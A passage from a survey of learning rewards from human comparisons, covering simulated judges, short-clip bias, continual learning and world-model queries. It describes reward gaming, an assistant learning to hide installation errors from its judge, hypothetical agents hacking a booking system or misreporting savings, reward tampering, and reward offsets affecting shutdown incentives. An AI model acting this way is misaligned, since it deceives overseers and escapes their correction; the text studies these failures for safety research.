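Their training method, called MAML, looks for starting weights that can adapt quickly. Write ψ for the starting weights and L_i for the reward model's loss on the comparisons from task i. For each earlier task, the method first makes a trial update:

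ψ_i = ψ − α × (gradient of L_i at ψ)

It then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss that remains after the trial updates:

ψ ← ψ − β × (gradient, with respect to ψ, of the sum of L_i(ψ_i) over all tasks)

α and β set the sizes of the two steps. MAML optimizes the weights to fit each task well after a small amount of further training, whereas ordinary pretraining would optimize them to fit the ten tasks well on average.

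On a new task, the system collects comparisons in sessions, as PEBBLE does. After each session, it resets the reward model to the starting weights and adapts it again to every comparison collected for that task. Hejna and Sadigh also tried continuing from the latest weights, which worked less well.

They gave their method a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget for each task. It reached nearly 100 percent success on almost all the tasks and matched training on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. But where PEBBLE's budget was 50,000 comparisons, the method still used 2,500, and they acknowledge that the most complex tasks need more feedback than they would like. The count also leaves out a great deal of help from pretraining, for which a program generated comparisons using the true rewards of the ten earlier tasks.

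When real people replaced the program, the pairs that the system chose because its reward models disagreed often looked identical to them. A person can't reliably rank two clips in which a robot's joints differ by a few degrees, even though a program can detect the tiny difference in true reward. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs, added more randomly chosen ones, and trained for longer between sessions.

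When people made the comparisons, PEBBLE could not learn to close a window, and the pretrained reward model did much better. PEBBLE did make real progress on closing a door, because a robot can do that by slamming its arm into the door. The pretrained model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, apparently because of the earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh think pretraining constrained the reward model too much here, and they expect that a task very unlike the earlier ones would be better learned from scratch. So a lifelong learner's past tasks could reduce the comparisons needed for a new task, or could mislead it about what the new task requires.

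### Why programs do most of the judging

At three to five seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours, and researchers usually repeat each experiment five or ten times. People's preferences also aren't available as a formula, so there is no exact score to check the agent against. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give these reasons in *B-Pref* for using programs as judges. They also note that a program that always answers correctly is unrealistic, and their benchmark adds programs that answer badly in particular ways.

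| Simulated judge | How it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward | Good |
| Noisy | Picks by chance, favoring the better clip more strongly when the gap is larger | Often poor |
| Error-prone | Reverses its answer 10 percent of the time | Often poor |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when neither clip earns much reward | Good |
| Tie-calling | Calls a tie when the clips' rewards are close | Good |
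| Short-sighted | Counts each step 0.9 times as much as the one after it | Shown only in charts |

The tests covered PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Skipping comparisons and calling ties did no harm, and on the hard four-legged task they were more useful than perfect answers. This supports Hejna and Sadigh's decision to let people skip. Wrong answers did much more damage, even though only one answer in ten was wrong.

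When Lee and colleagues tried the 2017 allowance for careless answers with the error-prone judge on a walking task, it helped very little.

The short-sighted judge imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip better than its beginning. In a clip of 50 steps, the last seven carry slightly more than half the weight. Lee and colleagues draw no conclusion about this judge in their discussion. It gives earlier steps less weight only within a clip of about a second, so the test provides no information about judges who fail to foresee what a behavior will lead to hours later. That kind of short-sightedness is more serious for an agent with long-term plans.

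All these flawed judges also make mistakes that don't depend on what the agent does. The robot hand that fooled its judges in 2017 caused a different kind of error, because every judge was likely to misjudge the same behavior in the same way. More answers can average out random mistakes, but they would only reinforce a shared error in the reward model. B-Pref's results, even those for its error-prone judge, may therefore overstate how well learning from human judges would work.

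Lee and colleagues also tried three schedules for the same total number of comparisons: a constant rate, the falling rate used in 2017, and a rising rate. The choice of schedule made little difference in most environments. This is mildly encouraging for a lifelong learner, because a constant rate suits an agent that keeps meeting new situations.

### Minutes of feedback from fifty people

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used ratings from an earlier study in which fifty people each watched an agent learn and moved a rating up and down between −1 and 1 as it played. They did this for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two others, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. A reward model fitted to their ratings then took their place, and the agent trained for another 15 minutes on bowling and another 50 on each of the other two games.

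The ratings drifted over time. Ji and Chen found pairs of nearly identical screens, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. They suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH around the same tendency.

One experiment turned a person's ratings into comparisons, on the assumption that the person's standard stays about the same within any five seconds. The ten ratings in that time form 45 possible pairs, and in each pair the moment with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Ten minutes of ratings can yield roughly 10,000 comparisons, but these all come from about 1,200 ratings and are far from independent.

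Ji and Chen then compared this method with a reward model trained to predict the ratings themselves. For the 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, comparisons worked better on all three games. Among all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse on the treasure hunt because some people's feedback was poor. Their second method trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, has the models vote on every pair, and uses the share of votes as the training label. It gave the best results for both groups, and on the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand.

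The voting method uses more human time than it appears to. Each treasure-hunt agent had ten minutes of one person's guidance, but its reward model drew on ratings from 50 people, which took more than eight hours in total. While people were watching, the agents learned from the game's own reward for success as well as from human judgment.

These agents kept improving for three to five times as long as people had supervised them. People watched them while they were learning, which may be why they did better than the 2017 Pong agent that received all its comparisons at the start. Fifty minutes is still a short time for a fixed reward model to remain useful.

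Ji and Chen avoid drifting standards by comparing only moments within the same five seconds, but over a long life this would leave no direct judgment of whether the agent behaves better now than it did a month ago.

### AI models as judges

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The system starts with a one-sentence description of the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally from one corner to the other. While the robot practices, the system picks two images at random from the robot's experience. It prompts the vision-language model to describe how well each image meets the goal, and then to choose the better one or report no difference. It discards the answers that report no difference and trains a reward model on the rest with the usual formula. It trains the robot with PEBBLE's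 method, including the relabeling.

The tests covered seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water without spilling it. All seven used the same prompt, and no human made any comparisons. The method did substantially better than earlier ways of getting a reward from such models, including asking the model directly for a score between 0 and 1.

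*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings use a vision-language model's answers more efficiently than comparisons do. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) keeps the comparisons but trains the policy on them directly. This simplifies training, but a lifelong learner would need to score new experience that nobody has compared, and an agent without a reward model has no way to do that.

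An AI judge almost removes the limit on the number of comparisons. People supply only a sentence describing the goal, plus the writing and photographs the judge learned from. But Wang and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which success is visible in an image or a short sequence of images. A still image of a full glass in the right place doesn't show whether the robot knocked something over on the way. A robot hand that only appears to hold an object could fool an AI judge as it fooled people in 2017, and the judge could then repeat the mistake thousands of times without anyone looking.

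Some goals depend on the order of events, which single images can't show. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary program, built from a formal description of the task, as the judge. The program tracks which subgoals the agent has completed in the correct order and picks the run that got further. If two runs completed the same number, it picks the one that ended nearer the next subgoal. The agents did better than those trained by methods that turn such descriptions directly into numerical rewards. This judge can assess a whole run, but only for tasks that someone can specify exactly, which are the tasks that least need human comparisons.

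### Results on physical robots

Hejna and Sadigh used their method to train policies for a robot arm in a simulator, with a program judging the comparisons, and then transferred the policies to a real arm. The arm had to reach a point in space or push a block to a target, and only the learned reward contained the target's location. When reaching, it stopped about 6 centimeters from the target on average, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. When pushing, it left the block 6 centimeters from one target and 19 from another, compared with 17 and 28 for PEBBLE.

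More recent work has used physical robots for harder jobs, with quite different forms of human input. The 2025 rating-based method also worked on a real manipulation task, and people supplied only a written description of the goal. Robometer needed no human judges either, because a program made its comparisons.

The clearest recent case of people judging a physical robot is the toast experiment by Torne and colleagues, which used 1,477 comparisons. One person could easily make that many, whereas PEBBLE needed tens of thousands for some simulated tasks. The two counts are not directly comparable, however, because the toast robot had already learned from demonstrations, while PEBBLE's agents had to learn their tasks from scratch using comparisons.

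### When the tasks keep coming

The number of comparisons no longer seems to be a serious obstacle to learning one well-defined task. For each of many tasks, a few hundred comparisons can be enough to train a simulated robot, and fewer if its reward model has already learned similar tasks. The evidence is strongest for synthetic judges and for goals that a viewer can recognize in a second or two of video.

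An agent with a stream of tasks would need such a budget again and again, so it matters whether each new task takes fewer comparisons than the last. Hejna and Sadigh's results give some reason to expect this, since training on ten earlier tasks cut the comparisons needed for the next by a factor of 20. But all their tasks used the same kind of arm on the same kind of table, and the comparisons for the earlier tasks contained no errors. A lifelong learner would build each reward model on earlier ones learned from fallible judges, and the judges' mistakes could accumulate. No experiment in this line of work has trained a reward model on a long sequence of tasks to find out whether the benefit of earlier tasks outweighs the accumulated errors.

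Hejna and Sadigh's system also faces an easier problem than a lifelong learner would. It adapts a copy of the reward model to one task at a time and never has to score the old tasks and the new one together. If a household robot learned to fold laundry and then to cook, a single reward model would have to keep scoring laundry correctly while it learned to score cooking. B-Pref doesn't test this either, and Lee and colleagues note that it also doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the robot's surroundings change.

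Several of these methods also require someone to know when a task begins. PEBBLE explores before its first feedback session, Hejna and Sadigh's system returns to its starting weights, and Wang and colleagues write a new description of the goal. If an agent chose its own projects, or moved gradually from one kind of work to another, its designers might have no clear point at which to take these steps.

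## Studies of how people judge long behavior from short clips

A judge can assess most of the tasks in these experiments from a second or two of video, which is long enough to see whether a window opens or a robot falls over. A clip that short would rarely show as much about a robot that looked after someone's garden for years. Suppose a judge sees two seconds of it watering tomatoes. The plants may rot three weeks later because the soil was already wet. The robot may also have left a tap running behind the shed, where the camera doesn't point. In another clip, the judge may favor the robot for standing beside dry plants with a full watering can, because it looks about to do something useful, although it has done nothing yet.

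These problems need different remedies. A longer clip might show the rot, and a second camera would show the tap. The last problem can remain even when the judge has seen everything, because the learner can still misinterpret the judge's answer.

### Consequences that arrive after the clip ends

The 2017 formula assumes that a person adds up the rewards inside each clip and tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and give an example in which the formula fails. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit a wall escapes with a scrape. Only the second car has touched anything and lost reward, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but Knox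 and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the second.

Their alternative assumes that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. It measures a clip by its regret, which, when actions have predictable results, is

regret = V(start) − [ sum of rewards in the clip + V(end) ]

Here V is the value of a situation for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. Regret is zero if the agent made no mistakes in the clip, and it grows with the cost of each mistake. The judge probably prefers the clip with less regret, and the probability follows the same curve as before. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100:

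| | Car heading for the wall | Car that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −5 |
| Reward in the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

The escaping car starts at −5 because a scrape is the best result it can still achieve. Judges who went by the sum of rewards would choose the car heading for the wall more than 99 percent of the time, while judges who went by regret would almost never choose it.

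The difference between the partial return and regret models also matters where luck plays a part or the reward comes late, as in chess or soccer, where most short clips contain no reward. The partial return model favors a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. The full version of the regret model corrects for luck, so it still treats buying the ticket as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which one they judge. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only the events visible in a clip, which would have pushed them toward judging outcomes.

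Knox and colleagues studied how people judge with less firm guidance by collecting comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The clips came from a grid world in which a delivery agent gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 if it ends up at a sheep. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model did, and agents trained on the rewards it inferred tended to perform better. The regret model also did better when a program generated the comparisons and each model learned from answers that followed its own assumption.

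This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, at least in a world small enough for them to work out the best route. The regret model relies on judges to foresee what the clip leaves out, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that judges who lack expertise are less able to tell good decisions from bad ones. A person who doesn't know that wet soil rots tomatoes will give the watering robot the top rating under either model. The learner also needs V to calculate regret, and V depends on the reward that the learner is trying to infer. Knox and colleagues used an approximation, but in a garden, let alone a whole life, working out how well an ideal agent could do from every situation would be most of the difficulty.

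People sometimes judge badly even when they know the consequences. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave the example of a person with an addiction. On reflection, the person may want to be free of it, but in the moment they may approve of an answer that feeds the addiction and dislike one that advises against it. A better model of how people foresee the future would not help here, because the person's judgments do not reflect what they foresee.

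Judges could instead wait for the consequences before they answer. The gardener's owner would see the rotten tomatoes, but only after the robot had watered the same way for three weeks and done thousands of other things that might have caused the rot. Alternatively, a computer could simulate the next three weeks and show the judge the result at once. The judge's answer would be only as good as the simulation, and a learner trained against a simulator for long enough could learn to exploit its mistakes.

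Showing whole attempts avoids some of this. If two attempts start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no luck, the one with the higher sum of rewards also has less regret, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is comparing reward or regret. The toast experiment by Torne and colleagues, which showed people pairs of complete attempts, comes fairly close to these conditions. But a task with no end, such as looking after a garden, can't be shown as a complete attempt.

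### Judges who reward a promising situation

A judge who thinks ahead can also cause problems. Suppose the gardener's judge prefers clips in which the robot is closer to finishing a job. Each job takes ten steps, and the reward model learns to give 0.1 for the first step, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 1.0 for the last. The next job starts again at 0.1.

| Behavior over 100 steps | Jobs finished | Total learned reward |
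|---|---|---|
| Finish each job and start the next | 10 | 55.0 |
| Reach the ninth step of the first job and stay there | 0 | 86.4 |

The robot gets more reward by hovering beside the goal than by reaching it. For finishing to be better in the long run, the reward for the last step would have to exceed 4.5, five times the reward for the step before it. The required reward also grows with the length of the job. If a job took 1,000 steps and the reward rose evenly in the same way, the last step would need a reward of about 500, so this mistake does the most harm on long projects.

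If the reward tracks the change in promise rather than promise itself, hovering earns nothing, stepping back and then forward again adds up to zero, and each finished job earns 1. This is potential-based shaping applied within each job. It works only if the system ignores the drop in promise when a new job begins, so someone still has to mark where one job ends and the next starts.

People who train agents by giving reward directly tend to give more positive reward than negative. An agent that counts future reward almost as heavily as present reward can then earn more by repeating a loop of mildly approved behavior than by finishing the task, which ends the reward. Knox and Stone, who introduced TAMER, encountered this problem and named it "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). The original TAMER agents avoided it because they never added up future rewards.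 A lifelong learner could not do the same without depending on people for all its foresight.

In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015), Knox and Stone turned simple tasks that end into tasks that continue. They found that this reduced the problems caused by people's general positivity, and in some cases removed them. This is encouraging for a lifelong learner, whose task never ends. But their successful algorithm updated its estimate of every situation equally often, which is possible only in a very small world. When they let the agent update situations near its current position more often, people's positivity caused problems even in tasks without an end. An agent in the real world learns mostly about the situations it visits, so it would face these problems too.

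Knox and Stone attributed the loops to a bias toward positive reward. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people give rewards as incentives, expecting the learner to collect as many as it can, as a reinforcement learner does, or as messages, expecting the learner to work out what they want. Their example is a dog whose owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. The owner is using the biscuits to show the dog which way to go, but a dog that only wants biscuits should walk back and forth along the path forever and never go in.

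Their participants, recruited online, taught virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started in the lower left corner and had to follow the path to the house in the upper right without entering the four garden tiles. In one experiment, 39 people each watched all 24 possible moves, with a different dog making each one. They responded to each move with a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers also asked which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would find worth having.

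Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat, based on the participants' estimates of what a dog would accept. On a scale where treats count as 1 and a shock as −1, one six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average of 1.20 per lap. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. They were rewarding a good position, much like the gardener's judge, although most of them had stated correctly beforehand that the dog was supposed to reach the house.

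These people had never seen a dog exploit their rewards, so they may not have thought about the incentives they were creating. Ho and colleagues therefore had people train a single dog over several days, without telling them that its improvement was scripted. Rewards fell as the dog got better, consistent with the assumption behind COACH. After two perfect days, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average. After seven, its total was no longer reliably different from zero, although people still rewarded each correct step toward the house.

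The experiments that tested the two possibilities most directly used dogs that actually learned. Each of 180 people trained a dog controlled by one of six algorithms for ten simulated days, with a bonus that depended on how well the dog later performed alone. Four of the algorithms tried to maximize reward, and two treated the feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The reward maximizers tended to stay outside and collect rewards along the path.

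The teachers didn't correct this by cutting the rewards that the dogs were exploiting. They gave slightly larger rewards to the algorithms that planned ahead, which exploited them best. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house, and punished steps backward or into the garden, taught all six, so the task itself was teachable. The same gap appeared in two experiments with 180 people each, one in which the dogs never moved at random and one in which the learners were drawn as preschool children.

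This is strong evidence about how people use rewards, though it comes from ratings of single moves in a tiny grid, during a training session with one simple goal. Comparisons change the problem but do not remove it. Suppose judges always prefer a clip of the dog stepping toward the house to one of it stepping away. A reward model could fit those answers by giving +0.5 to a step forward and −0.5 to a step back, so that a round trip earns nothing. It could fit them equally well with +0.9 and −0.1, so that every round trip earns 0.8. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, which is 1 in both cases.

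To settle which is right, judges would have to compare the round trip with something better the dog could be doing, such as going indoors. They can't do this from clips shorter than the round trip, because two seconds of walking toward the house look the same whether or not the dog is about to turn around.

Knox and colleagues describe a related error that comparisons can miss. Suppose a task costs the agent 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward model adds 2 points to every step, each step earns 1 point, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparing two equally long clips can't expose this error, because the extra points raise both sums by the same amount. They call the resulting performance "catastrophically poor" on grid tasks that end, unless the learner gets some other fix. The extra points do no harm if the task never ends or always lasts equally long,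 which may partly explain why researchers so often give tasks a fixed length.

The zero point of the reward matters even for a lifelong learner, because its owners may want to switch it off. If its behavior can affect how long it keeps running, a reward that is positive on average gives it some reason to keep going, and one that is negative on average gives it some reason to stop. Comparisons between equally long clips do not determine whether the average is positive or negative. In the 2017 system, a routine rescaling step set the zero point.

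The regret model does better on both counts. In a task that can end, adding a constant to the reward changes which decisions are best, and therefore the regret of each clip, so the judges' answers can reveal a wrong constant. If judges recognize that a hovering robot should have finished, the regret model can also learn from their disapproval without assigning a low reward to the place beside the goal. Like the algorithms that Ho's participants could teach, it treats a judge's answer as evidence about which actions were right. It does not help when judges prefer to watch the robot hover.

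### Facts the judge cannot see

In 2017, the camera's position made judges think the robot hand was holding an object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed the general case in which judges see only part of what an agent does. In their model, a judge sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares clips by the reward expected under that belief. The standard method assumes that the judge saw everything, so it learns a reward for how good the behavior looks and trains the agent to maximize that.

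Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software on someone's computer. The judge reads only a log of the results, and the assistant can add an instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation fails and the assistant hides the error, the log shows nothing about the installation, just as if the assistant had never tried. Suppose that a working installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that installation works half the time. Suppose also that when the log shows nothing, the judge assumes a hidden failure with probability 0.25 and no attempt otherwise. These numbers are invented, but the structure of the example comes from Lang and colleagues.

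| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0 | 2.25 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.5 |

Showing errors is actually best, but hiding them looks far better to the judge. Training strengthens whatever earns more approval, so the agent can learn to hide errors without any wish to deceive. With these numbers, showing errors would earn more approval only if the judge were more than 83 percent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. In simulations by Lang and colleagues over a range of beliefs and penalties, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their calculation predicted.

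In the second example, the log doesn't show a successful installation by default, but the assistant can choose to print a long, tedious record that the judge would rather not read. If the judge suspects that no record in the log means the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to print one every time. If the judge is too trusting, the assistant learns to skip the installation, since the log looks the same either way.

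Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a truly optimal agent, it makes the judge overestimate it more and looks better. It shows overjustification if, compared with a truly optimal agent, it gives up true reward to be underestimated less. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, which tells the adviser more but leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that when what happened determines the evidence the judge sees, any agent that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal agent that doesn't look optimal.

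The proof assumes that the learner has unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same kind would not help. It also assumes that judges are more consistent than real people, so its conclusion is probably too optimistic. Judges would be immune only if they knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge.

A short clip is only partial evidence about a lifelong learner because it leaves out everything the agent did before. Dragan gives two hypothetical examples. In one, an assistant has to book a table at a full restaurant, so it breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves. In the other, an AI programmer writes code that passes review and causes subtle problems only once it is in use. The reward model learns from the reviewers to favor code that gets accepted, which is slightly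 different from code that works. Other researchers had already found language models misleading human evaluators who lacked time or expertise.

If a learner goes wrong because it misreads its judges, it could try to account for what they didn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this by telling the learner exactly how a simulated judge formed beliefs from the log. The corrected learner found the best behavior in three of four test cases where the standard method went wrong. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, the judge's answers weren't enough to determine the goal.

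The judge's answers don't always settle the reward, because different behavior can produce the same log. When an installation succeeds, for example, the log looks identical whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. A learner therefore can't tell from the answers how much worse hiding errors is, and could wrongly conclude that it is very good. Some rewards that fit all the answers lead to worse behavior than simply trying to look good to the judge. Where the answers do settle the reward, Lang and colleagues showed that a small error in the beliefs attributed to the judge causes only a small error in the learned reward.

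Nobody could write down a real judge's beliefs about every possible history of a garden, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modeling beliefs about a smaller number of features that people care about. If the learner had a model showing that judges believed the robot hand had grasped the ball, it could credit their approval to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position. They propose building these models from large pretrained AI models. So far this is a theory with a preliminary plan for using it, and the learner would need information about how its judges were mistaken.

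Dragan favors the more modest precaution of keeping the system uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. If that uncertainty reflected how little evidence the system had about hidden errors, the system could act cautiously or ask. She adds that this does not help when the feedback is consistently wrong in one direction, because the system would become confident in the wrong estimate.

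### Longer clips and the time they take

Longer clips help with all three problems to some extent. The judge sees more of the consequences and more of the earlier actions, and a robot that hovers beside its goal for ten minutes no longer looks promising. But longer clips take more time to judge. In 2017, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length once the clip was long enough to understand. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person could make 5,760 to 9,600 comparisons in an eight-hour day. If each clip lasted ten minutes and the person watched both at normal speed, they could make only 24.

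Each of those 24 answers would also have to cover much more behavior. At 15 steps per second, a ten-minute clip contains 9,000 steps, and a single choice between two clips does not show which steps mattered. A judge who could mark the good and bad moments in a long recording would provide more information, but would again face the difficulty of judging each moment without knowing how it turned out.

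Lang and colleagues point to a compromise in which judges examine a few cases thoroughly and many others quickly. A garden owner might spend one afternoon a month going over the robot's work and otherwise glance at clips. The monthly inspections could reveal which kinds of clip mislead, if the problems show up within the month.

No one can watch the whole recording of a project that lasts many months, so the judge will need a summary. If the agent writes the summary, it chooses the evidence by which it is judged. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing when they are not. Their analysis excludes such cases by assuming that what the judge sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on what the agent reports.

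## Experiments in which the agent and its world keep changing

A judge's comparison of two clips describes the agent's behaviour at the time, but the reward model keeps using it long afterwards, when the agent, its surroundings and the judge may all have changed. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) define continual learning broadly enough that the situations an agent meets, its observations, its available actions, the effects of those actions and the reward can all change over time. Benchmarks often reduce this to a sequence of tasks, each fixed while the agent learns it.

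An agent that gets its reward from people's comparisons faces four kinds of change. It visits situations that no comparison covered. Its reward model changes while its value function still reflects the old one. The features inside its networks shift as its world model grows. And people change their minds, sometimes because of something the agent did.

### Situations that no comparison covered

The 2017 Pong agent that never learned to score had comparisons only from a beginner's play. Conversely, a reward model fitted mostly to skilled behavior may be unable to teach a beginner. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together in the usual way, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from random starting weights. If the reward model had captured the task, the new agent should have learned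 it too.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for strong movements. A program made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers kept this number fixed and varied the first agent's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more practice, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse. The researchers trained ten reward models at each setting and five new agents on each model, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

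They suspect the cause is the mix of clips. An agent trained for 8 million steps practices for about 160,000 steps between rounds, so it becomes good early and then supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward model is therefore trained on many comparisons between good strides and has little evidence about how a robot gets from flailing to running. A new agent starts by flailing, where the model has little basis for its rewards.

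In a second experiment, the agent lives in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the true reward favors staying in the inside half. The first agent mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons covered the outside. With a single network as the reward model, some of the new agents did much better than the first agent, but nearly as many earned almost nothing, because the network had given some outside cells a higher reward than anything inside. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first, because averaging flattened these false peaks. The first agent scored about the same with one network or five, so its score would not have revealed the problem.

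Both tasks are simple, and McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in them may not help on a larger scale. In another small grid, practice beyond about 400,000 steps made the reward model less accurate, but new agents still learned well from it.

A lifelong learner could become a beginner again in some respects, even though nobody would replace it with an untrained agent. If it got a new arm, or lost a skill it had not used for years, the reward model would have to guide it through clumsy stages that recent comparisons no longer showed. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that only gets the first agent to behave well should not be called reward learning. "At most, it is a preference-based policy learning technique," they write. On that view, the first agent's good behavior depends partly on the earlier versions of the reward it learned from.

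### Judging behavior before it happens

A reward model could cover more situations if people judged them before the agent got there. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system called ReQueST to do this. The system first records an agent exploring and fits a world model to the recordings. It then searches for an imagined stretch of behavior τ that maximizes

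J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability that the world model gives to the behavior, J(τ) measures how useful it would be to ask about it, and λ sets how realistic the behavior has to be. The system uses four versions of J:

| The system looks for imagined behavior that | Reason for asking about it |
|---|---|
| makes the networks in the reward model disagree most | The answer is likely to change the model |
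| has the highest predicted reward | The judge can catch bad behavior that the model would reward |
| has the lowest predicted reward | The model gets more examples of danger |
| differs most from what the judge has already seen | The answers cover more kinds of behavior |

The judge labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, then the system refits the reward model and searches again. Once the judge is satisfied, the agent uses the world model to choose the plan with the highest predicted reward.

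In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square while avoiding a trap in the upper right. It started beside the goal during training and beside the trap in the final test. Methods that could get feedback only on behavior the agent had produced learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

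Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favor their method, and the judge was a program that always answered correctly. Their results on realism are more informative about real use. In the square, the system did best with λ at zero, because it could then ask about places the training agent would rarely reach. In a car-racing game, it did best when every imagined step followed the world model's predictions, because judges have trouble labeling images of impossible events. So the questions that would prepare a lifelong learner for the most unfamiliar situations are the hardest to answer reliably.

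*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people instead of the program and a three-dimensional arena instead of the flat square. The agent saw the arena through its own camera and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when it stepped on a button. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Two rounds of feedback took another 10 hours. The judge watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, rather than comparing clips.

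| Agent in the arena with a cliff edge | Apples eaten | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 1 | Fell in about half of its test runs |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward | 3 | More than 900 in training, at best |
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than ordinary reinforcement learning |

All the falls during ReQueST's training came from contractors who slipped while exploring. In a second arena, the ordinary agent received its reward through the distance between two blocks on the floor. It learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST's agents could do the task. A lifelong learner's reward mechanism would also be part of the world it acts in, so it matters that people could discourage the tampering by judging imagined examples of it first.

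The predicted reward rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by manually adding a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, a sign that the agent had just eaten the apple. The agent still relied mostly on the reward model, but the fix depended on someone knowing what success looked like.

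Of the 170 hours of human time, 94 percent went into the world model, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves. This division might suit a lifelong learner, which would build its world model from its own experience anyway and could reuse it for every new goal. But that experience would have to include danger, or something close to it. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is nothing between a safe grip and a broken cup. They also assume that people can recognize unsafe behavior, which they expect may not hold for tampering by more capable systems.

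Later systems return to comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) asks people to compare runs generated by a world model, and starts its reward model from human demonstrations. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that systems of this kind keep people waiting while a computer searches for each batch of questions. In their method, a person plays a car-racing game for a few minutes inside the learned world model, occasionally crashing on purpose. A program then samples pairs of clips from this play, and the person compares them in a single round.

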